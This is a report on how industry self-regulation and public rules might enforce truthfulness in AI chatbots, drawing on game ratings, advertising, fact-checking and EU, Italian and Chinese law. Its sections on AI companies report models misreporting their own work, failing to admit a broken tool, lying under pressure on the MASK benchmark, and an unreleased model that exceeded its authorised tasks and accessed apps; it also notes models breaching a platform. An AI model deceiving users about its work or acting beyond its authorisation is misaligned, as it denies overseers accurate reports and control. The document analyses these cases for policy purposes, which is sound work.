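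Other products make a useful comparison, because they also had industry labels and the FTC tested them in the same way. The percentages of teenagers who managed to buy them were:

| Product | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Music CDs with a parental advisory label | 72% | 64% | 47% |

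Enforcement of age ratings differed even within a single chain. In 2012 the FTC found that Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy them. Target's managers and the FTC's publicity were the same for both products, so the cause was probably something specific to games. The retail council's audits are an obvious candidate, though the tills may also have prompted cashiers to ask for identification more often for games.

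Publicity probably mattered as well. The Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey* says that people in the industry were "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results, so the shops apparently learned something about themselves. Later surveys named the chains. For example, the FTC (2008) reported that GameStop had turned away 94% of the teenagers.

The industry also feared legislation. GamesIndustry.biz's *ESRB promises heavy fines for publisher nondisclosure* reports that the ESRB's president announced the $1 million fines to a congressional subcommittee amid repeated attempts to control game sales by law. Kotaku's *FTC: It's Increasingly Difficult for Children to Buy M-Rated Games* reports that two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to back the ratings with penalties just as the 2008 figures came out. This resembles the economic models in which an industry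 improves just enough to prevent a law.

In 2011 the Supreme Court largely removed the threat of legislation by ruling that the law could not restrict the sale of violent games. The rate of sales to teenagers was still 13% in spring 2012, which suggests that the threat was not all that had kept shops from selling to them. But one year is too short to be sure. Shops may have kept checking ages out of habit, and the FTC was still watching them.

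Enforcement was weak where nobody had been checking. In 2009 the FTC found that all six retail websites it examined would accept gift cards, which anyone could buy with cash, for M-rated games. The ESRB had not rated most mobile games. A truthfulness scheme could similarly work well on a company's main website but miss its developer interface or the products other companies build with its model.

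Undercover shopping also measures only whether shops obey a rating, not whether the rating is right. The ESRB rated *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* M without knowing that the game's files contained a hidden sexual scene. After players unlocked the scene, the ESRB changed the rating to adults only. InternetNews' *'Grand Theft Auto,' FTC Settle Over Secrets* reports that the publisher put the cost of the resulting returns at $24.5 million. This was far more than the maximum fine, but the publisher bore that cost only because outsiders found what it had left out.

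### Advertising

Advertising self-regulation is closer to AI truthfulness, because its rules concern whether statements are true. In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, judges disputed claims. Its cases start with competitors' complaints or its own monitoring. The NAD cannot impose fines. According to BBB National Programs, if an advertiser refuses to take part or to comply with a decision, the NAD refers the matter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can decide whether to act.

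In September 2025, for example, the National Advertising Division referred a skincare company to the Federal Trade Commission after the company gave no substantive response to questions about its sun cream. The company had advertised the cream as safer than conventional sunscreens, which it said contained toxic ingredients (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Refers Primally Pure to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

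Most companies respond to inquiries. BBB National Programs' *Direct Selling Self-Regulatory Council 2025 Activity Report* (2026) covers a sister programme for companies that sell through individual salespeople. It gives a participation rate of 91% and five referrals to the authorities, which together imply roughly 55 inquiries. The inquiries covered 560 claims about earnings or business opportunities and 48 about products.

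In Britain, a committee of advertising trade bodies writes the code for non-broadcast advertisements and the Advertising Standards Authority enforces it. A levy on advertising spending pays for the work. The authority publishes its rulings, can ask media owners to refuse an advertiser's business, and can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, which can take them to court. It gets tens of thousands of advertisements changed or withdrawn every year.

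These figures show that advertisers take the bodies seriously, but not how much advertising is true. A company can take part in an inquiry and keep making false claims elsewhere. The total number of withdrawn advertisements also depends on how hard the authority looks. The same goes for the NAD's caseload, which grew from 2023 to 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). Estimating a compliance rate for all advertising would require checking a random sample.

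Relying on competitors to find errors could work well for AI. A customer may never notice that a chatbot got a deadline wrong, but Google has the skill to find OpenAI's errors and a commercial reason to report them. Correcting the errors would be harder than in advertising, where a company can withdraw the offending sentence. A chatbot writes new sentences for every user, so a ruling would have to require a lower error rate on a type of question.

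### Does official surveillance explain the difference?

Game shops and advertisers had a public agency watching them, while most of TRUSTe's customers did not. In a broader test, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and significantly less likely when they had a poor compliance record.

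The study also found that facilities kept their promises more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This seems to conflict with economic models in which the threat of intervention makes industries behave. The finding and the models could both be right if steady inspection motivates companies while a direct threat mostly produces hasty promises. Another possible explanation is that regulators threatened the facilities in the most trouble, although a company's past record would account for some of that.

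A lack of surveillance doesn't fully explain why Responsible Care failed. American chemical plants had to publish their toxic releases, and King and Lenox describe the chemical industry as one of the most measured in the country. But many of the releases were legal. An inspector could act against a plant that broke the Clean Air Act, but not against one that ignored the association's request to go further than the law. Short and Toffel's results concern behaviour that the law already covered, so they give less reason to expect surveillance to make AI companies keep a truthfulness promise that went well beyond the law.

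The finding about poor compliers is also a bad sign for average truthfulness, because a voluntary code may work best for companies that were already careful, while the companies with the most errors have the most room to improve.

### Fact-checking on Facebook

Social media companies have more direct experience of enforcing truthfulness, though for their users' statements rather than their own. In December 2016 Facebook, now part of Meta, launched a programme in which outside organisations checked posts, and it began paying them the following year. Fact-checkers needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit. The network assessed applicants' impartiality and their openness about sources, funding and methods.

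The fact-checkers chose which posts to rate, but Meta decided which were eligible and exempted those by politicians. If the fact-checkers rated a post false, Facebook put a warning label on it and showed it to fewer people. It also reduced the reach of accounts that repeatedly shared false posts. So the certifier could vouch for the fact-checkers, but Meta controlled the programme's scope and the penalties.

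Good evidence shows that such labels affect people who see them. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Even among people who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 12.9%. These labels were about specific claims, which may be why they worked better than general warnings that a chatbot can be wrong.

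But the experiments labelled a large proportion of the false headlines, while fact-checkers could review only a small part of what people posted on Facebook. If they label one false post in ten and everybody sees the label in time, a 27.6% reduction in belief for that post lowers total belief in the ten posts by less than 3%. The other nine may also become more credible, since Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when only some false headlines had warnings, people rated the unlabelled ones as more accurate. If belief in each of the other nine rose by just over 3%, the benefit would disappear. However, this arithmetic leaves out Facebook's decision to show false posts to fewer people, which could have mattered more than the label.

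On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, which lets users write corrections and shows the ones that people with differing views rate as helpful. The US programme ended that April, while fact-checking continued in other countries.

The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg, returned to the presidency. When a reporter asked whether the change was a response to his threats, Trump said "probably". Meta may also have believed its stated reasons. Either way, Meta was free to end the programme however good the fact-checkers' work was. In the economic models, an industry makes its rules stricter because it fears the government, but a government can also want looser rules.

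### From pledge to law in the European Union

The European Union also began with a voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed in 2018. They promised steps such as cutting off advertising money to those who spread disinformation and acting against fake accounts, and they reported on their own progress. In its 2020 assessment, the European Commission found that the companies had applied the code unevenly, that the code lacked common definitions, and that there was too little comparable data to judge the results.

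A stronger version followed in 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Large platforms had to report twice a year and develop indicators of how much disinformation they carried. Signing remained voluntary, and Twitter withdrew in May 2023. That autumn, a pilot study for the code compared six platforms in three countries and found the highest proportion of disinformation on Twitter, by then called X. The company had also changed its owner, staff and moderation rules, so the study doesn't show that leaving the code caused the problem.

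By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society and allows fines of up to 6% of global turnover. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the act, effective July 1, 2025. The annual independent audits that the act requires now cover the commitments each platform has signed. Breaking a commitment doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but it can count as evidence that the platform has failed to deal with a risk.

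As the consequences became more serious, some companies promised less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, and that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before they came under the act. Auditors can't fault a company for failing to meet commitments it has dropped. In the formula for average falsehood, linking a code to law may raise compliance among covered companies while reducing how much the rule demands of them.

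X remained subject to the Digital Services Act after leaving the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine did not rest on a finding that X had let too many false statements spread. The EU has taken a similar approach to general-purpose AI, with a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with a law.

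### What the successful schemes had in common

Game shops had a specific rule, outsiders who tested whether they followed it and published the results by name, and a credible threat of something worse if they failed. Advertisers had a body that could judge particular claims and refer companies to an agency with legal powers. Responsible Care started with vague rules and self-assessment, and TRUSTe depended on fees from the sites it was supposed to judge. King later drew similar conclusions in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), writing that effective programmes rely on pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and also seem to need impartial evaluation.

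Independent checking looks insufficient by itself. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, added it in 2005 without a measurable improvement, which suggests that certifiers needed a stricter rule to check against. Facebook's fact-checkers were also independent, but Meta stopped using them in the United States. They seem to have needed a programme that Meta could not cancel.

A handful of cases can't show how much each feature contributes, because the successful schemes had several at once and researchers tend to study famous programmes rather than a random selection. The tasks also differed in difficulty. A cashier selling a game can ask for identification in a few seconds, and the shop loses one sale at most, whereas making a chatbot more truthful takes research and may make it less popular. Good enforcement of game ratings might therefore be a poor guide to what the same arrangements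 would achieve for AI.

These studies also mostly compare members of a scheme with non-members, or one year with another. None compares a private rule with a statute covering the same behaviour. They therefore don't show whether a law requiring the same vague management practices as Responsible Care would have improved on its poor record on pollution, or whether a law would have been less successful than game ratings.

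## What AI companies have done under their own rules

Several of the largest AI companies publish rules about truth or honesty for their own models. Those models handle much of the public's chatbot use, so self-regulation already has wide coverage. Limits on how often a model may be wrong are much harder to find, as is anyone outside the company with the power to enforce them.

### What the companies promise

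OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". One of the Spec's principles is "Seek the truth together". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it compared the ideal model to "a high-integrity human assistant" and explained that users and developers can override most of the Spec, within limits OpenAI sets. For example, a travel company that puts the model on its website could change some of the defaults.

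Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the constitution's definition of "truthful": "Claude only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". Evans and colleagues would call that honesty rather than truthfulness, because a model that sincerely believed the election was on November 4 would meet the definition by saying so, even if the date was wrong.

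Under the constitution, Claude should also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence. This is closer to a truthfulness standard, because a calibrated model that is 90% sure of its answers will be wrong about one time in ten. But calibration doesn't set how sure a model must be before it answers. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to avoid errors by refusing too much. A third-party summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic describing excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm or dishonesty.

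xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that it wants its model Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking". In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI attached a number to a related aim. It would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that finds out what a model believes and pressures it to say something else. xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for its successor, Grok 4.1. The newer model was worse and still passed. MASK's designers set out to provoke lies, so these rates are no guide to ordinary use, but a limit of 50% puts little pressure on a developer.

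Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, the trade publication THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. These provisions could stop an agent from cheating, but they would do little to stop a model from giving a wrong election date. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

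### Who checks the promises

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI mostly check themselves. According to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic tests how closely Claude follows that document and publishes the results to be open about where Claude falls short. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central review before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends and whose results can stop even OpenAI's own staff from using it.

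If a model breaks its developer's own rules, the company can retrain it, add a safeguard, delay it or release it anyway. Breaking those rules gives a user who acted on a false answer no obvious right to compensation. OpenAI's terms of use warn customers not to treat its models' answers as their only source of truth.

A company can also change its rules. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks. The revision may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI also introduced monitoring that added about 20% to computing costs. But the 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards.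 A truthfulness rule with the same exception would become weaker as competition increased.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), xAI's cards for Grok, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises an older Anthropic card.

| Company and test | What the company counts | Result |
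|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, conversations flagged by users | Answers with any factual error, and answers that repeat the flagged error | GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, coding deception | False reports about work done, checks made or tools used | Sol's rate was about four times Astra's |
| OpenAI, broken search tool | Failure to admit that search was unavailable | Sol's rate was about ten times Astra's |
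| Anthropic, SimpleQA Verified | Correct answers to short factual questions | 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, ECLeKTic | Answers to hard questions in 12 languages | 12.1% incorrect and 55.2% "unsure" for Mythos Preview |
| xAI, MASK | Statements that contradict the model's beliefs | 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for Grok 4.1 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the companies, because each company used different tests. The figures also do not measure average truthfulness. OpenAI warns that its flagged conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. It also ran the deception tests without the instructions its products normally give the model to discourage deception.

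Even a comparison between two OpenAI models could make the newer one look better than it is, because the flagged conversations come from users of earlier models. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. If testers use only the questions the old model got wrong, the new one will fail only about 10% of them, although it is no more accurate overall. The actual bias would be smaller, because real models share many errors and the old model might not repeat all of its own. A random sample of conversations would avoid this bias.

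Anthropic's use of public benchmarks makes its results easier to check, since outsiders can put the same kind of question to a released model. But the headline numbers can still make a model look better than it is. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes Mythos Preview as well calibrated on ECLeKTic because it tended to answer "unsure" rather than give a wrong answer. However, it gave a definite answer to only 44.8% of the questions and got 12.1% of all questions wrong, so about 27% of its definite answers were wrong.

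The tests also change from card to card. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra had a coding deception test. The contents list of its October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a test called "Blocker Deception" in its place. Companies have good reasons to replace a test, especially one that models have learned to pass, but a regulator tracking a company's models over time would need the old test too. OpenAI did rerun Astra on some updated tests and added the results to the September card.

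Publishing so much does allow criticism. One outside review, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, accepted most of OpenAI's main safety claims but called some of its conclusions about Astra's alignment unjustified. On September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limitations. It later corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly. Companies also decide which models get a card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover the Pro version.

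### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex because of its own test results. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for how it reported its work to users. Jain also described what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

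The decision presumably hurt OpenAI somewhat. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was due to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. But GPT-6 Astra was still available, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. If customers got GPT-6.2 that day, they waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have been released.

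Outsiders could verify little beyond the fact that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. IANS and Ray give neither the model's scores nor the pass mark, and the public could not test the unreleased model. A sceptic could suspect that OpenAI had another reason for not releasing it, such as a better model already in training. Jain's explanation still deserves some weight, since a company gains little by announcing that its newest model deceives people.

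The decision also concerned a narrow kind of truthfulness, whether the model reported its own work accurately. An agent that claims to have tested software when it hasn't is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Users are less likely to notice a mistake about a court ruling or a voting deadline. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had the 59% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. That rate is a poor enforcement target, but it suggests OpenAI was stricter about models misreporting their work than about models guessing at facts.

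### Scores for voluntary commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI at the White House's request. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded each company's public disclosures using a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

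The scores measure whether outsiders could tell that a company had kept its word, so a company that scored zero on security may still have guarded its model weights well without saying so. They are an even less direct measure of truthfulness. None of the eight commitments limits false statements, so a company could score 100% even if its chatbot gave the wrong election date. The closest commitments concern labelling AI-generated audio and images and reporting what models can and cannot do.

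Disclosure can also decline when it is voluntary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI developers out of 100 for openness about matters such as training data and the effects of their models after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from the new questions and companies in the 2025 index.

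### Certificates on sale

AI companies can already pay to be audited and certified. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, among other things, that the organisation has a policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had earned the certificate.

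ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of false answers, so an honest auditor could certify the developer of an inaccurate chatbot, much as Responsible Care's certifiers could pass a heavily polluting plant. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer that looks for errors may well fix some, but certification isn't evidence that it did.

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents launched by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in 2025, comes closer to testing truth. It covers reliability as well as security and privacy, and calls for outside experts to test agents for hallucinated outputs every three months. These tests examine what a product does, and repeating them helps address changes to the software after certification. But measuring hallucinations is different from keeping them below a common limit. An agent that answers questions about refunds also needs very little information,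 so its certificate would not reassure someone who asked a general chatbot about medicine.

The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents. This could give it a stronger incentive to certify carefully than the certifier in Strausz's model, who loses only future fees after passing a bad product. If the insurance covers losses from false answers, lax certification leads to larger claims. The incentive is weak for errors that nobody notices or that cause no financial loss.

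### App stores and cloud services

Evans and colleagues hoped that gatekeepers might enforce truthfulness, and the two main app stores have some rules about accuracy. Apple's App Review Guidelines forbid false information and features, such as fake location trackers. Apple also warns that medical apps may face closer review if they could give inaccurate information. Google Play's policy on AI-generated content, in force since early 2024, makes developers responsible for keeping prohibited content out of their apps' answers. Google's examples of violations include demonstrably deceptive or false election content.

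Read literally, Google's rule covers Muse Spark's November 4 answer. But a ban on false election content is hard to apply to a chatbot that gets most election questions right, and neither store publishes a maximum error rate or a factual test that chatbots must pass. Google would also have to judge its own chatbot, Gemini, by any rule it enforced against rivals.

Cloud services, through which businesses rent models from several developers, leave accuracy mostly to the customer. Amazon's responsible AI policy forbids customers to use its services for intentional disinformation, but doesn't cover honest mistakes. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions must assess the risks and arrange suitable testing and human oversight, but they decide what is suitable. A cloud service could do more at little cost by showing each model's error and refusal rates next to its price. Erlei and colleagues'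 experiment suggests that some buyers would use these rates.

### Antitrust law and a joint standard

A company that delays a model to make it more truthful may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies could solve this by adopting a standard together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

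In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

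The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption and published their replies in *AI & Antitrust* in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would then know which kinds of cooperation the agencies considered safe, though customers might still sue.

A truthfulness standard should be easier to defend than a slowdown, because it can improve the product without limiting how much anyone sells. American courts usually weigh an industry standard's benefits against its harm to competition. Companies could probably agree, with little legal risk, to publish their error rates on a shared set of questions about voting. Agreeing to refuse all such questions would be riskier, since it would take a service away from users. The riskiest agreement would bar companies from releasing a new model until its error rate falls below 1%, which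 looks much like the slowdown that the subscribers complained about.

Companies could also use a standard against a rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for an official letter implying that a small firm's boiler safety device broke the society's code. An executive of the dominant manufacturer had helped arrange the letter, and its sales staff used it to discourage the small firm's customers. A truthfulness body whose experts worked for OpenAI and Google would face the same risk each time it failed a smaller developer's chatbot. It could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria, admitting any developer and keeping competitors' employees out of individual decisions. If a legislature set the error limit instead, companies could comply without agreeing on anything with each other.

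## Accuracy duties and required warnings in Europe and China

Public rules bind companies that would never have signed a voluntary code, but they can impose very different duties. A duty to warn would require the company whose chatbot gave voters the wrong election date to tell users that answers may be wrong. A duty to take reasonable measures would require it to try to prevent such errors, for example by connecting the chatbot to official election websites. The wrong date itself would be a violation only under a duty to be accurate.

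Europe and China have rules of all three kinds, and some laws mix them:

| Rule | What it requires | Enforcer | Largest penalty | Known effect on AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Consumer Code | Clear warnings that answers may be false | Competition authority | €10 million for breaking a binding commitment | New notices, but no measured change in answers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy, with published figures | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None yet, because the duty starts in December 2027 |
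| EU data protection law | Accurate personal data, and reasonable steps to correct errors | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | People can ask OpenAI to remove false claims about them |
| China's generative AI measures | Effective measures to improve accuracy, and no "false and harmful" information | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension, or fines under other laws | Many refusals on politics, but no measured effect on ordinary facts |

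### Italy's cases over missing warnings

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In 2025 it opened cases against the Chinese developer DeepSeek on April 2, the Turkish company behind Nova AI on May 30 and the French developer Mistral on June 3. Nova AI is an app that gives access to other companies' chatbots. The AGCM suspected all three companies of not telling users clearly enough that chatbots hallucinate.

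Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, relied on the Consumer Code's ban on unfair commercial practices, which covers leaving out information that consumers need. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains that the AGCM treats choosing to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the chatbot is free.

DeepSeek's only general notice, "Generated by AI, for reference only", appeared in English even when users wrote in Italian. Reuters' *Italy regulator probes DeepSeek over false information risks* (2025) quotes the AGCM's complaint that the warnings were not "sufficiently clear, immediate and intelligible". DeepSeek replied that its users already knew enough and that nobody had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It said it was reducing them with better training data and by letting its models consult outside sources.

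Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate and that its help centre had a page on the subject. It also argued that Italian consumer law didn't apply until the company began actively promoting its chatbot, Le Chat, in Italy. That was on May 29, 2025, five days before the AGCM opened the case.

Italian law lets the AGCM make a company's commitments binding and close the case without deciding whether there was an infringement. The AGCM accepted DeepSeek's commitments on December 16, 2025, Mistral's on February 17, 2026 and Nova AI's on April 21, 2026, and fined none of the companies. It announced all three outcomes on April 30 in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

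DeepSeek promised a permanent notice in Italian under the text box telling users always to check the answers, the same warning on the sign-up page, and a further warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Mistral warns users that Le Chat can make mistakes and links to its terms of service, now in Italian, under which users should not treat its output as their only source of truth. Nova AI promised a similar notice and a clearer explanation that it passes on other chatbots' answers without combining them. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of up to 30 days.

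The cases led companies to change their notices fairly quickly. According to the AGCM's (2026) decision on Mistral, the company had already made every promised change except translating its website when the authority accepted its commitments. Officials can also check compliance easily by opening the chatbot and looking for the banner.

Nobody seems to have measured whether users were better off. The AGCM's announcement includes no figures on errors or on how people used the chatbots, and the experiments on warnings give little reason to expect a large benefit. Mistral could double its error rate without breaking any of its commitments. The AGCM could easily have asked for a measurement. DeepSeek's banner appears in Italian when the user writes in Italian, so the company could have compared how often users who wrote in Italian opened sources before and after the change, with users who wrote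 in another language as a control.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce the hallucinations themselves, in three stages (AGCM, 2025). It would filter low-quality material out of its training data, then train its models on specialised questions and answers, and finally give them access to current information from authoritative sources. The AGCM called this an experiment in self-correction, but said the warnings alone would have been enough to close the case.

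It set no starting error rate, target or test. As PPC Land points out, DeepSeek has to report that it has taken the measures, but not that errors have fallen. If errors fell, only a comparison with developers who made no such promise could show whether the promise was the reason, as in King and Lenox's comparison of chemical plants.

The cases also led to a disagreement between regulators. Italy's communications authority, AGCom, refused to give the AGCM an opinion. It argued that the chatbots worked like search engines and so came under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces in Italy. The AGCM tested this by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was fine and asked how the user was. The AGCM concluded that a chatbot isn't simply a search engine, and that consumer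 law would apply either way. AGCom reserved the right to act on its own, so it could still pursue a company that had settled with the AGCM.

In November 2026 the AGCM opened another case, this time against Use AI, which sells access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one subscription. Radiocor's *Antitrust* reports that the case concerns hallucination warnings as well as trial offers, usage limits and cancellation rights. The AGCM evidently still regards missing warnings as a consumer problem.

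### The AI Act's accuracy requirement

The EU's AI Act imposes an accuracy duty on high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lives, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

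The act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy. *Recital 74* ties the level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This resembles Evans and colleagues' comparison with contemporary AI systems, and the required level should likewise rise as AI improves.

Publishing accuracy figures could help buyers, as the compulsory EnergyGuide label does, but how much it helps depends on the measure. If only 5% of job applicants are suitable, a system that rejects everyone makes the right decision 95% of the time. Article 15 requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks, and doesn't set a common test that would let buyers compare two companies' figures.

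The duty hasn't started, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

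Systems on the market before the first date are exempt from the requirements unless their developers substantially modify them afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI products change so often that companies and regulators will probably argue about what counts as a substantial modification.

The duty will not cover most chatbot conversations. The act counts systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but a general chatbot that answers a question about the election date probably isn't one. If high-risk systems produced 2% of all AI statements and each cut its falsehood rate from 20% to 10%, the falsehood rate across all AI statements would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The benefit could still be large for someone whose loan or medical treatment depends on a statement from one of these systems.

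Under the act's *Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, must document how they trained and tested a model, including evaluation results. They must give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not delay them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce certain large-scale risks.

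None of these provisions limits how often a model may state falsehoods. The AI Office could ask for a developer's hallucination results, but a high hallucination rate would not by itself break the law. Other provisions require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated content, but these notices don't help readers decide whether a statement is true.

The amendment does make enforcement more centralised. According to Orrick, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies on site or remotely and recover its costs when it finds a breach. If the EU ever set an error limit for chatbots, the AI Office could enforce it, but it would still need people able to measure the errors.

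### False statements about individuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader accuracy duty, but it applies only to information about identifiable people. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Personal data includes a false claim that a candidate has a criminal record, but not a wrong election date.

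Italy's data protection authority, which is separate from the AGCM, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because its statements about people were not always accurate. OpenAI restored the service a month later after making several changes, including letting people ask the company to erase inaccurate information about them. OpenAI said that correcting the information was technically impossible at the time.

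The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints that test the duty more directly. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of a reply that it lacked the information. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could not block it without blocking other information about him. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base. Although a birth certificate would be enough to check the date, the Irish authority told the news site TechCrunch in March 2025, 11 months after the complaint, that it was still handling the case.

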